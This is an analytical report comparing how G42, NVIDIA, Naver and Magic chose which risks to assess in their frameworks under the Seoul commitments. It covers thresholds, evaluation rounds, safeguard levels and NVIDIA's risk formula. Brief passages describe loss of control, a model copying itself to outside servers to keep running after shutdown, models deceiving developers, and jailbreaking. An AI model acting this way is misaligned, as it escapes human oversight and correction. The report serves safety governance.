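# How G42, NVIDIA, Naver, Magic and other smaller Seoul signatories choose which AI risks to assess

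## The Seoul commitments and the companies compared

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises by AI companies about the severe risks of their most capable models. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 with sixteen signatories, and four more companies had joined by 7 February 2025. Every signatory promised to publish a framework describing how it would assess and manage severe risks, in time for the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

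Each company could choose which risks to cover, and their choices differed widely. G42 of Abu Dhabi built its framework around biological weapons and hacking. The South Korean internet company Naver began with the fear that AI might disempower humanity. The chip designer NVIDIA listed both unlawful discrimination and weapons of mass destruction. Magic, a Californian developer of coding models, included AI systems that copy themselves from server to server.

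### What the signatories promised

The text, as copied in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four describe a procedure:

1. The company assesses the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable use and misuse.
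2. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless something reduced it, and monitors how close a model is to crossing them. It explains how it arrived at the thresholds and gives specific examples of intolerable situations. Trusted outsiders should have a say, including the company's home government where appropriate.
3. The company states how it will find and apply mitigations that keep risk within the thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour or better protection for unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief would need to run the model).
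4. The company sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. It continues to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

In the other four paragraphs, the signatories promise to keep improving at all this, assign staff and resources to it, be open about how they carry it out, and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. They don't have to disclose information that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree. A company could apparently keep the promise about outsiders by explaining that none take part.

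The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company whose models are well behind the leaders therefore has very few obligations, and no outside body decides which models qualify. Signatories also have broad discretion in setting thresholds, which they may base on the model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the deployment setting, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them.

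The text of the companies' commitments does not list the risks they should assess. It refers to "severe risks" and "severe and novel threats" without defining them or giving examples. It does not mention biological weapons, and it mentions cybersecurity only as something the companies should invest in to protect their own model weights, not as a risk from models that could help people carry out attacks. The governments were more specific in a separate Ministerial Statement, which 27 nations and the European Union agreed on the final day of the summit. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the statement's examples of severe risk included help with acquiring chemical or biological weapons and the ability of AI to evade human oversight.

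This gap matters because the later steps depend on the thresholds, and each threshold applies to a particular harm. If a company never sets a threshold for cyberattacks, its promise to stop never applies to them, however good its models become at carrying them out. Paragraph I does oblige signatories to assess "the risks posed" by their models, including cyberattacks, but they have to explain only the thresholds they set, so they can leave out a risk without explaining why.

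### Risks, thresholds and autonomy

A risk domain is a class of harm, such as biological weapons, that a company chooses to assess in its framework. Within a domain, the company may set a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, for example, a model crosses one threshold when it can significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. To check a model against such thresholds, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it can do something that would enable severe harm.

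Frameworks also differ in whose actions they guard against. Misuse is harm that people cause intentionally with a model, such as when a criminal gets a chatbot to write ransomware. Loss of control is harm that arises because people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, a model might copy itself to outside servers and keep running after its developer tried to switch it off.

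Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human approval, which is different from loss of control. NVIDIA's framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of software that monitors the entrance of a shop. The software carries more risk as a fully autonomous agent than under supervision, because its errors can turn into actions before anyone looks at them. Nobody has lost control of it in either case, since the shopkeeper can still unplug it.

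### The usual set of domains

The nearest thing to a standard list comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) described an emerging consensus on three domains:

- CBRN threats, where the main worry is that AI could give people with few resources abilities that only a small number of well-resourced actors have had.
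- Advanced cyber threats, meaning attacks on critical infrastructure that get past current defences or need much less expertise than before.
- Advanced autonomous behaviour, which takes in systems that pursue objectives in conflict with human intentions as well as systems that rapidly improve themselves, for example by automating AI research.

The third domain is the most loosely defined. It combines loss of control with the concern that AI research might move too fast for governance to keep up, and the Forum concedes that there are no established methods for assessing this domain.

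The Forum justifies including only these risks by giving four features that make a risk suitable for a framework. The model has to add risk beyond what existing tools such as search engines allow. The harm has to be very large, on the scale of many people hurt or tens of billions of dollars lost. There has to be a credible, even if unlikely, path to that harm. The harm should also be sudden or irreversible, so that there may be no time to react. A biased hiring model would normally fall outside a framework by these tests because the damage builds up gradually and the employer can correct it, though it may be serious for the people the model rejects. Companies usually handle such problems under their ordinary risk policies.

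The Forum also separates two kinds of threshold. An enabling capability threshold is the point at which a model could help to cause extreme harm if the company released it without additional safeguards. An acceptable deployment threshold (or training threshold) is the standard for whether the model may go ahead with its safeguards on. For example, if a model did well enough on a biology test to cross the enabling threshold, the company would add filters that block dangerous questions, and the decision to release would depend on whether the filters work.

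Companies disagree about what to measure the added risk against. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Meta asked whether a model enables anything that existing tools, including other companies' models, do not. The Forum warns that a baseline that moves as new models come out can lead to "risk creep", where many small increases add up although no single model crosses a threshold. The choice of baseline largely determines the result for a company behind the leaders, because a weaker model will almost always look harmless compared with stronger ones already on the market.

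The Forum's list is a limited yardstick for small companies because it records what the biggest developers agree on. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Even their frameworks differed, as the Forum found that each covered at least two of the three domains, and Meta's then covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. The gap has since narrowed, as Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that by February 2026 every member named advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Some frameworks go beyond the three domains, such as version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which has a threshold level for harmful manipulation.

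### Who signed and who published

The text of the commitments lists the sixteen original signatories. MLex (2025) reported that the British government added the four later ones when it updated its official page for the commitments (2024) three days before the Paris summit. METR, a research organisation that studies how AI companies test for dangerous abilities, tracks the frameworks. It counted twelve companies with a published policy in the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

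| | Signed in May 2024 | Joined by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| In METR's count of published policies | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Not in the count | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.AI |

METR had already counted the same twelve in March 2025, a month after the deadline, so the following nine months brought no new company onto the list. (IBM and Samsung did publish documents on AI governance or safety, but METR does not count them as frameworks for severe risks.)

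The changes on record since December 2025 are revisions by companies that were already among the twelve. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 to version 3.4. Naver replaced its framework in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a non-profit's report card on AI companies, credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached, but criticises them for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

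### G42, NVIDIA, Naver and Magic

G42 is a technology company in Abu Dhabi that develops AI systems and deploys them for outside customers. The online summary of its *Frontier AI Safety Framework* refers to G42's own "frontier AI models" but gives no measurement of how close they are to the leading models.

NVIDIA, based in California, is mainly a hardware company. It dominates the design of chips for training and running AI, and it also releases its own models for others to build on. Simkin and colleagues write that it has no frontier models under development, but they define a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models, while the Seoul definition also includes models that match them.

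DT Next's *Naver unveils AI safety framework to respond to possible risks* describes Naver as South Korea's biggest internet portal operator. Naver builds the HyperCLOVA X family of language models, which focus on Korean. It claims to have been the third in the world to build a very large "sovereign" model of this kind, and it now uses AI in search and shopping services that may combine its own models with other companies' models.

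Magic, a San Francisco company, works on automating AI research and coding, and its stated goal is artificial general intelligence. It claims "frontier-scale" training in a job advertisement, *Software Engineer*, while its safety policy describes the deployment of frontier coding models as a future step.

Their framework documents, in order of date:

- Naver: NAVER's *AI Safety Framework* (2024), 17 June 2024, less than a month after the Seoul summit.
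- G42: *Frontier AI Safety Framework*, out by 6 February 2025, the date of The National's *Abu Dhabi G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025).
- Magic: *AGI Readiness Policy*, out by March 2025, when METR counted it.
- NVIDIA: *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, also out by March 2025; the current text applies from August 2025.
- Naver again: NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), 7 July 2026, in which the company refers to the 2024 version as a "Beta".

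METR's December 2025 edition records which of nine common elements each of the twelve policies contains. The results for these four companies follow, with Naver's based on its 2024 document.

| Element | G42 | NVIDIA | Naver | Magic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | yes | no | no | yes |
| Security for model weights | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Safeguards on deployed models | yes | yes | yes | yes |
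| Conditions for halting deployment | yes | no | yes | no |
| Conditions for halting development | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | yes | no | no | no |
| Stated timing of evaluations | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Accountability | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Plans to update the policy | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A "yes" here means that METR found the element in the document. It doesn't measure how strong the element is or whether the company acts on it. G42's perfect score calls for extra caution because METR helped write the framework, along with SaferAI, another organisation that reviews AI companies' risk management. The framework was therefore likely to include the elements METR looks for.

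The two rows on halting relate most directly to the Seoul commitments, in which signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Of the four companies, only G42 sets conditions for halting both development and deployment. NVIDIA and Naver have no capability thresholds, but this is less clearly a breach, because signatories may define thresholds in other ways and NVIDIA does rate its models by a numerical score.

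Going by METR's list of threat models, Magic comes closest to covering the Forum's three domains. It covers cyberattacks, automated AI research and self-replication, and potentially biological weapons. G42 covers biology and cyber but not yet autonomous behaviour. NVIDIA covers CBRN and cyber, and adds persuasion and discrimination, which are not on the Forum's list. Naver's 2024 categories, loss of control and misuse, are so broad that almost any severe harm would fit into one of them, so they give little indication of which tests a model will face.

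## G42: tiered safeguards for biological and cyber capabilities

G42's framework sets capability thresholds for helping people develop biological weapons and for carrying out cyberattacks. The company tests its models for both abilities and adds safeguards in steps as the models become more dangerous.

### How G42 chose and worded its thresholds

G42 began with an internal analysis of the risks. Cabral (2025), in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework*, reports that outside AI safety experts advised the company as it looked at several domains, "including biological risks, cyber security and autonomous operations in specialised fields". In its press release, G42 (2025) names METR and SaferAI among the experts who supported the work. Neither Cabral nor the press release explains how G42 narrowed these domains to two, biological and cyber. SaferAI's researchers later graded G42's framework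 as one of twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

METR quotes the framework at length in the March 2025 edition of its comparison. In those passages G42 presents biological threats and offensive cybersecurity as "an initial list" of hazardous capabilities to monitor, and it gives each a threshold:

- A model crosses the biological threshold by "enabling an individual with only introductory biology experience in developing a biological weapon", for example through detailed advice or by automating biological processes. It also crosses it by "facilitating the design of novel biological weapons with substantially greater potential for damage".
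- A model crosses the cyber threshold by "automating powerful cyber offensive operations against unsecured or secured targets", if the attacks could do critical damage.

The first half of the biological threshold is about a beginner who could not make a weapon alone, but the second half, about designing a new weapon, doesn't mention beginners. Experts are the people most likely to design a new weapon, so a model could meet the second half without being useful to a beginner.

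The first half is close to what other companies use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes most published biological thresholds as slight variations on whether a model makes it much easier for people with little scientific training to get, make or use a biological weapon than it would be with their other resources. G42's wording omits that comparison, whereas Amazon's requires "material uplift" beyond what people can get from public research or an internet search. G42's threshold could therefore be stricter, since a model might cross it by giving help that a determined beginner could have found elsewhere. But testers have to decide for themselves how much help counts as "enabling".

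The cyber threshold is even vaguer. One cyber threshold in Google DeepMind's framework at the time was a tenfold or greater cut in the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack. G42 gives no number and leaves "powerful" and "critical damage" to judgement. Its threshold is also about automation, so it is unclear whether a model would cross it by making a human hacker far more effective without carrying out the attack itself. But G42 includes attacks on unsecured targets, which a model could probably manage well before it could break into a well-defended network.

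### Two rounds of tests

G42 says it will evaluate its models throughout their lifecycle, in up to two rounds. The first round uses benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), some of them open-source and some its own. In this round, G42 presumes that its model is below the threshold if it scores lower on the relevant open-source benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have found to be definitively below the threshold. G42 runs the second round, which consists of in-depth evaluations, only if the first cannot rule out a dangerous level of ability.

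This is a reasonable way for a company behind the leaders to save money. In-depth biology tests are expensive. They can involve specialists writing and grading questions, or trials that measure how much a model helps novices. It makes little sense to repeat them for a model that does worse than one already known to be safe. The shortcut becomes harder to use as G42's models improve, because it needs a stronger model that is still below the threshold. METR notes that by early 2025, OpenAI had described versions of its deep research model without safeguards as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

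The shortcut has two weaknesses, though. A benchmark may miss the skill that matters, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Other developers also normally test their models against their own thresholds. If a developer's threshold is higher than G42's, a model could fall below it and still exceed G42's.

G42 promises to use capability elicitation in its evaluations, which means making a serious effort to get the best performance out of a model. Testers may rewrite prompts, retrain the model so that it stops refusing, or let it use software tools. G42 may also test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages. An English-only test could underestimate a model that works best in Arabic.

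G42 is less prepared for biological design tools, AI models that help scientists design things like proteins. It acknowledges there is less research on how to evaluate these tools or reduce their risks, and says it needs to develop measures "over time". The tools are particularly relevant to the second half of the biological threshold, which covers the design of more damaging weapons. They may also matter more for G42 than for a company that only makes chatbots, since G42 says it works in molecular biology.

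### Four levels of safeguards

G42 has two parallel sets of safeguards. Deployment Mitigation Levels protect against users who try to misuse a product, including by jailbreaking it (tricking the model into ignoring its safety rules). Security Mitigation Levels protect against people who try to steal the model's weights or other sensitive data. The table combines the standards METR quotes with the measures G42 lists on the framework's summary page. Red-teaming, which appears in both columns, means having testers act as attackers.

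| Level | Deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new safeguards against catastrophic risks. | No new safeguards; G42 might release the weights openly. |
| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably get advice on CBRN weapons or automate powerful cyberattacks. Measures: real-time monitoring, prompt filters, detection of unusual behaviour. | A malicious person or group, even a state-sponsored one, is highly unlikely to get the weights. Measures: access controls, red-teaming, simulated attacks. |
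| 3 | The product withstands sophisticated attempts at misuse. Measures: red-teaming, phased rollouts, adversarial testing. | The weights and key algorithmic secrets are safe from concerted attempts with state support. Measures: encryption, access that needs several people, checks on every user and device. |
| 4 | The product withstands concerted attempts at misuse with state support. Measures: "maximum safety protocols". | The weights are safe from concerted attempts with state support. Measures: "maximum security measures". |

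Level 2 of each set appears to be the response to both current thresholds. G42 says it will update the framework with a more advanced threshold once a model reaches a current one, and that the new threshold will require stronger safeguards, such as level 3. The level 2 deployment standard also matches the two current thresholds, since it addresses weapons advice and automated cyberattacks. G42 describes deployment level 3 as suitable for models "approaching significant capability thresholds", which sounds like an earlier stage than crossing one, but it probably means the more advanced thresholds it has yet to write.

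The security levels are harder to make sense of. Levels 3 and 4 have nearly the same standard, though level 3 is slightly broader because it includes algorithmic secrets. Level 2, the first real threshold, is meant to make theft highly unlikely even by state-sponsored groups. The research organisation RAND has a widely used five-step scale for the security of model weights. Its second step is meant to stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, and G42's level 2 is closer to the upper half of the scale. Access controls and simulated attacks are unlikely to be enough to meet that standard, so either G42 has set itself a very hard task or it doesn't mean the standard as strictly as it wrote it.

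### A model that crosses the biological threshold

Suppose G42 trains a chat model for Arabic and English. On open-source biology benchmarks, it scores higher than every outside model that evaluators have found to be safely below the threshold. G42 therefore can't use the comparison with those models to conclude that its own is below the threshold, and the first round of tests cannot rule out a dangerous level of ability.

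G42 then runs in-depth evaluations. Its testers retrain a copy of the model so that it no longer refuses, give it search tools, and question it in both languages. They find that it can guide someone who has taken one introductory biology course through steps that would normally stop a beginner, and conclude that the model has crossed the threshold.

G42 now has to meet level 2 for both deployment and security. For deployment, it adds filters and monitoring, then has testers try to get weapons advice from the finished product. The standard is that even a determined attacker should not be able to do this reliably, so one successful attempt would not necessarily be a failure. For security, G42 has to protect the model weights against theft. It also can't release them openly, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards, and G42 mentions open release only at level 1.

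G42 says it must "restrict" deployment if its deployment safeguards aren't good enough. METR counts this as a condition for halting deployment, but the wording is weaker than that. G42 could presumably still sell the model to a small group of approved customers, whereas the Seoul commitments rule out any deployment if a company can't keep the risk below its threshold. A restricted release might well satisfy both G42's rule and the Seoul commitments if vetting the customers reduced the risk enough, but G42 would have to show that it did.

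If security falls short, G42 must pause further development of the model's capabilities. This keeps the problem from getting worse, but the existing weights could still be stolen. Anthropic's policy at the time also provided for deleting the weights if the company could not protect them adequately even with temporary measures. The passages of G42's framework that METR quotes include no such step.

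Finally, G42 would have to define the next threshold. Until then, it would have a model above its only biological threshold and no rule for when level 2 safeguards stop being enough. The clause that METR quotes contains no deadline for this.

### Whether the thresholds cover autonomy

G42 has described its thresholds in two incompatible ways. It says in the press release that they assess "biological threats, cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and autonomous decision-making risks". On the summary page, it lists biology and cyber but describes "Autonomous Operation and Advanced Manipulation" as "potential future additions for high-impact use cases".

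The summary page is the accurate one. The framework lists two risks, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, and METR lists the same two in its account of what each company's policy covers. The press release may reflect the earlier risk analysis, in which, according to Cabral, G42 considered autonomous operations. But the framework sets no threshold for autonomous operations, so it never requires G42 to add safeguards or pause development because of that risk.

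The framework covers autonomy indirectly. The cyber threshold concerns attacks that a model can automate, and testers may let a model use tools as an agent to bring out its full abilities. The framework should therefore catch an agent that can carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. It would not catch a model that could copy itself to rented servers and keep running there, unless it was also dangerous at hacking or biology.

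### Other risks missing from the list

Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are also missing, although seven of the twelve policies METR compared in March 2025 covered all four CBRN categories, and Meta's covered chemical and biological weapons. The omission is odd because G42's level 2 deployment safeguards are supposed to block advice on CBRN weapons in general. A model's ability to help with chemical weapons doesn't trigger those safeguards, so a model that was excellent at chemistry but mediocre at biology and hacking could stay below every threshold and be released with level 1 safeguards. G42 does have some way of testing for this, since its public X-Risks Leaderboard includes chemistry.

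G42 also leaves out automated AI research. METR lists it with biological weapons and cyberattacks as one of the three most common threat models, but only six of the twelve policies covered it.

Of the risks G42 leaves out, loss of control would be the hardest to add. G42 says its deployment levels are for "denying bad actors access to dangerous capabilities", and its security levels are also meant to keep people out. Filtering users' prompts would do little to stop a model from deceiving its developers. Google DeepMind's framework proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning for signs that it might undermine human control. If G42 adds autonomous operation to its list, as the summary page suggests, it will probably need a new kind of safeguard as well as a new threshold.

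G42 does not explain these omissions on the summary page or in the press release. The word "initial" suggests that it meant to start small and add more later. Leaving out loss of control at first is understandable, because even a company that covered it could be unsure how to test for it. In a draft framework from the same month, xAI described its plans for evaluating and mitigating loss of control as "not yet fully developed". That reason doesn't apply to chemical weapons, which other companies were already including alongside biological ones.

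### The governance board, outside reviews and updates

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the framework. When G42 announced the framework, the board had four members: Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, who led it; Adele O'Herlihy, head of responsible AI; Alexander Trafton, head of technology risk; and Martin Edelman, general counsel. The board regularly reviews whether the company's most capable models comply with the framework, investigates reports of non-compliance, and prepares a plan for responding to it. It passes serious cases to the Executive Leadership Committee, which must also approve any changes to the framework.

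All four members held management posts at G42. Jackson, who led the reviews, was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that built the safety test suite. These ties make the outside checks more important, though they don't mean the reviews are bad.

G42 has described its annual external reviews in two ways. In the framework, it says they will assess whether the framework is adequate by industry standards. In the press release, it says they will "ensure compliance". A reviewer could judge adequacy by reading the framework and comparing it with other companies' policies. Checking compliance would require access to G42's test results and records, and would show much more about whether the thresholds affect what the company releases.

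G42 also promised annual transparency reports containing "key safety insights and risk assessments". It planned to spend the framework's first six months on governance, basic security and defining capabilities, which may partly explain why the thresholds are so loose. Over the following six months, it would expand its safeguards, red-teaming and monitoring. Counting from publication, that first year ended in February 2026, and an annual report and external review would have been due by about then.

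G42 does not appear to have revised its framework. A web version of METR's comparison lists new version numbers for the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none for G42's, and G42's download page mentions no revision. Since G42 has to update the framework when a model reaches a threshold, this suggests that it has not declared one reached. Its models may not have come close, or G42 may not have tested them thoroughly enough to know.

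## NVIDIA: scoring a model by its use, capabilities and autonomy

G42 starts with a short list of dangerous abilities and tests whether a model has them, whereas NVIDIA first scores a product from 1 to 5 on what it is for, what it can do and how far it acts without human approval. The highest of the three scores determines how much review the model gets. In a second stage, which is compulsory for the riskiest products, engineers score individual hazards with a formula.

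The scheme suits NVIDIA because the company makes AI for cars and robots as well as language models, and a model that recognises road signs won't help anyone build a weapon. The scheme works much less well for general-purpose models, and worst for those that anyone can download, because NVIDIA can't know what people will do with them.

### The preliminary assessment

Simkin and colleagues call the first stage the Preliminary Risk Assessment. It takes place during the design phase and produces a model risk (MR) score. The table below lists the main entries from their version, which they describe as non-exhaustive, and adds the review each score requires. An API lets people use a model online while it runs on someone else's servers.

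| | MR1 | MR2 | MR3 | MR4 | MR5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Manufacturing, financial services, education, agriculture | Healthcare, robotics, transportation, politics | Defence and security | (no entry) |
| Capabilities | Object detection, clustering, recommendation, machine translation | Text generation, image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning | Image manipulation, molecule discovery | Many "distinct" capabilities, biometric identification | Many "undefined" capabilities |
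| Autonomy | API | Deterministic agent (same input, same action) | Non-deterministic agent | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Autonomous agent without user approval |
| Review | Engineers document test results | Same as MR1 | Engineers document test results and safeguards; periodic review | Detailed assessment; business unit leader approves | Detailed assessment; independent committee approves |

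A model's MR score is its highest score on any of the three criteria, so two low scores can't offset a high one. However, a model that scores 3 on all three criteria gets the same review as a model that scores 3 on one and lower on the others.

No use is rated MR5, so even a military model reaches only MR4 on use alone. But any agent that acts without a user's approval is MR5, however trivial its job. The software watching the shop entrance would need approval from the same committee as a frontier model if it could lock the doors on its own.

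The committee may also be less independent than it sounds. Simkin and colleagues' example is NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee, so "independent" presumably means separate from the team that built the model. Stelling and colleagues found no mention of internal or external audits in the framework.

### A molecule model and a general-purpose model

Suppose NVIDIA builds a model that proposes new drug molecules and offers it to hospitals through an API. It scores 3 for healthcare, 3 for molecule discovery and 1 for the API, which makes it MR3. The engineers have to document their test results and safeguards, with periodic review. No independent committee sees the model, and no business leader has to approve it. Software that recognises surgical instruments would also be rated MR3, since it is for healthcare too.

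The MR3 requirements are light for a model that might be able to design poisons as well as medicines. Simkin and colleagues suggest adapting MoleculeNet, a benchmark for chemistry models, to test whether a model can generate toxic compounds. But they suggest this in their discussion of frontier models, and MR3 doesn't require such a test. NVIDIA may demand more in practice, because the preliminary assessment also determines which parts of the detailed one are mandatory and which are only recommended. Simkin and colleagues don't specify which parts apply at MR3.

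Suppose the model is a general-purpose chatbot, also behind an API, whose abilities nobody has fully mapped. It scores 1 on autonomy, 5 on capabilities, and only 1 on use because it has no intended industry. Its highest score is 5, so NVIDIA has to complete a detailed assessment and the committee has to approve it.

Scoring "no intended industry" at 1 seems backwards, because a model built for no industry could end up in any of them, including defence, which scores 4. Here the capability score makes up for it only if the assessor calls the capabilities "undefined". If they call them "distinct", the model drops to MR4. If they write "text generation", which also describes a chatbot, it drops to MR2, and nobody outside the engineering team has to look at it. Simkin and colleagues place frontier models at MR5 but give no test for telling "distinct" from "undefined" in models just behind the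 frontier.

### How a model can move down a level

Ordinary safeguards don't lower an MR score. The perception software in a self-driving car, for example, stays at MR3 even if it works perfectly and has backups. This is a good rule, because otherwise a team could avoid a review by pointing to the safeguards the reviewers should be checking.

NVIDIA can lower a model's score from MR5 to MR4 by defining its operational design domain (the conditions under which it should work), testing it in those conditions, and technically blocking its use anywhere else. For example, it might test the chatbot only on customers' questions about graphics cards and add a filter that rejects every other topic. A business unit leader, rather than the committee, could then approve the model. That leader probably wants the product to ship, and so would be a less detached reviewer than the committee.

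The lower score is justified only if the filter works. The filter would not remove any of the chatbot's knowledge of chemistry, so the chatbot would be as dangerous as before if someone got past it. Simkin and colleagues say NVIDIA's red team attacks the model and also tests each guardrail separately, which should catch some weak guardrails.

Scores can also go up. If NVIDIA changes a product's use from transportation to defence, the model moves from MR3 to MR4 and needs a business leader's approval before release. NVIDIA also repeats an assessment if it significantly modifies a component, if operating conditions change, or if a hazard turns out to be frequent or severe.

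### The detailed assessment and its formula

The second stage, the Detailed Risk Assessment, has five parts: specifying the use, identifying hazards, analysing them, mitigating them, and evaluating the risk that remains. NVIDIA builds these into a "v-model", an engineering process in which each design step has a matching test. Engineers can add safeguards to the system, the model or the training data when they are working on a complete system, such as a robot, but only to the model or the data when the model has no specific use.

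The engineers score each hazard as follows:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The first bracket is the severity of the hazard and the second is its observability. The possible values are:

| Term | Values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
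| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

The last two terms are scored in reverse, so a hazard that is harder to detect gets a higher value for detectability. The lowest score is 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the highest is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

Small disagreements about the inputs can change the score greatly. Suppose an engineer gives a hazard a low probability and the middle value for everything else. The score is 2 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 8. A colleague who rates every term one step worse gets 3 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 48, and another who rates every term one step better gets 1. Simkin and colleagues don't explain how to choose between ratings such as "low" and "medium" probability, so all three engineers could claim to have followed the method.

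This may be why Stelling and colleagues' summary of NVIDIA's framework lists both a "robust risk modeling methodology" as a strength and "lacking risk modeling" as a weakness. They give NVIDIA 50% for prioritising hazards by severity and probability, one of the better results among the twelve companies. But they give it 0% for a precise method of risk modelling, because NVIDIA doesn't explain how it arrives at the numbers or set out the steps by which a hazard would lead to harm.

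### The disinformation example

Simkin and colleagues give one worked example, for a model that could spread disinformation. NVIDIA adds three controls, which lower the model's risk score from 49 to 5. Blocking toxic prompts makes the hazard less likely, rate limiting (a cap on how much each user can generate) slows its onset, and an invisible watermark makes the output easier to detect.

The published values cannot produce the first number, 49. With a frequency of 4, the two brackets would have to multiply to 12.25, for example with 3.5 in each, but neither bracket can total 3.5. No lower frequency works either. Perhaps NVIDIA uses finer values internally, or changed the scale after someone wrote the example.

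The nearest possible score is 48. For example, a highly probable, permanent, instantaneous and latent hazard with uniform predictability scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 48. NVIDIA's three controls can then reduce that score to exactly 5, calculated as 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1).

The mistake in the first number matters little because the table is only a template. The drop to 5 is more worrying because it depends on the prompt filter cutting the probability of disinformation from "high" to "very low". The other two controls alone, as scored here, would reduce the risk only to 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 20. Prompt filters can stop crude requests, but a campaign that asks for a thousand polite, slightly false product reviews may contain no toxic prompts. Simkin and colleagues offer no test results to support such a large reduction.

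It is also unclear whether 5 is low enough. NVIDIA compares the remaining risk with the initial risk, which measures how much the controls helped, but it sets no maximum for the remaining risk. A drop from 64 to 32 would also be an improvement. The Seoul commitments, as AGORA records them, require signatories to keep risks below their thresholds. NVIDIA's MR scores serve as thresholds for review, but without a maximum, the company has no limit to keep a hazard's score below. Stelling and colleagues note that NVIDIA could easily fix this by setting a maximum score for the risk that remains after mitigation.

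Separate risk management teams at NVIDIA have the authority to intervene in development timelines and launch decisions, and Simkin and colleagues mention mechanisms to pause development "when necessary". But NVIDIA sets no hazard score at which it must pause, so whoever is in charge at the time decides.

### Catastrophes that score 16 out of 64

NVIDIA's measure of severity covers how long a harm lasts and how suddenly it starts, but not how many people it hurts. An event that instantly kills one person therefore gets the same severity score as one that instantly kills a million.

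This makes the formula particularly bad at handling the risks that the Seoul commitments are about. A catastrophe that is very unlikely but permanent, sudden, undetectable and random has the worst possible value for everything except frequency, and it scores 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16 out of 64. A hiring model whose bias is highly probable, intermittent, gradual, latent and uniform scores 4 × (1 + 0.5) × (2 + 1) = 18. The formula therefore ranks the hiring model as the greater risk, no matter how many people the catastrophe would kill.

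The formula includes the probability of a harm but not its severity. There is a case for ranking a near-certain harm above a remote one, but it would normally depend on how severe each harm is as well as how likely. By contrast, California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, defines a catastrophic risk by the amount of damage, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

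Simkin and colleagues warn against reading too much into any individual score. They write that people perceive risk differently and that the relative levels across models and types of risk are "far more valuable". This is a fair answer to complaints about the difference between 48 and 49. But it doesn't address the score's omission of the death toll, because comparisons between hazards are misleading when one of them could kill a million people and its score doesn't reflect that.

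The MR score isn't part of the formula, and it reflects where people will use a model more than the worst thing that could happen there. NVIDIA could still argue that the score accounts for the stakes, since healthcare ranks above retail.

### Four hazards for frontier models

For ordinary products, NVIDIA's engineers consult a repository of hazards, which the company compiled from stakeholder consultation, market data and databases of past AI incidents. A database of incidents is little help with a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Simkin and colleagues therefore say that frontier models also require attention to "speculative risks that may or may not be present in the model", and they list four hazards:

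- Cyber offence, such as discovering or exploiting weaknesses in computer systems.
- CBRN risks, such as help with developing and using weapons of mass destruction.
- Persuasion and manipulation, such as influence operations and disinformation.
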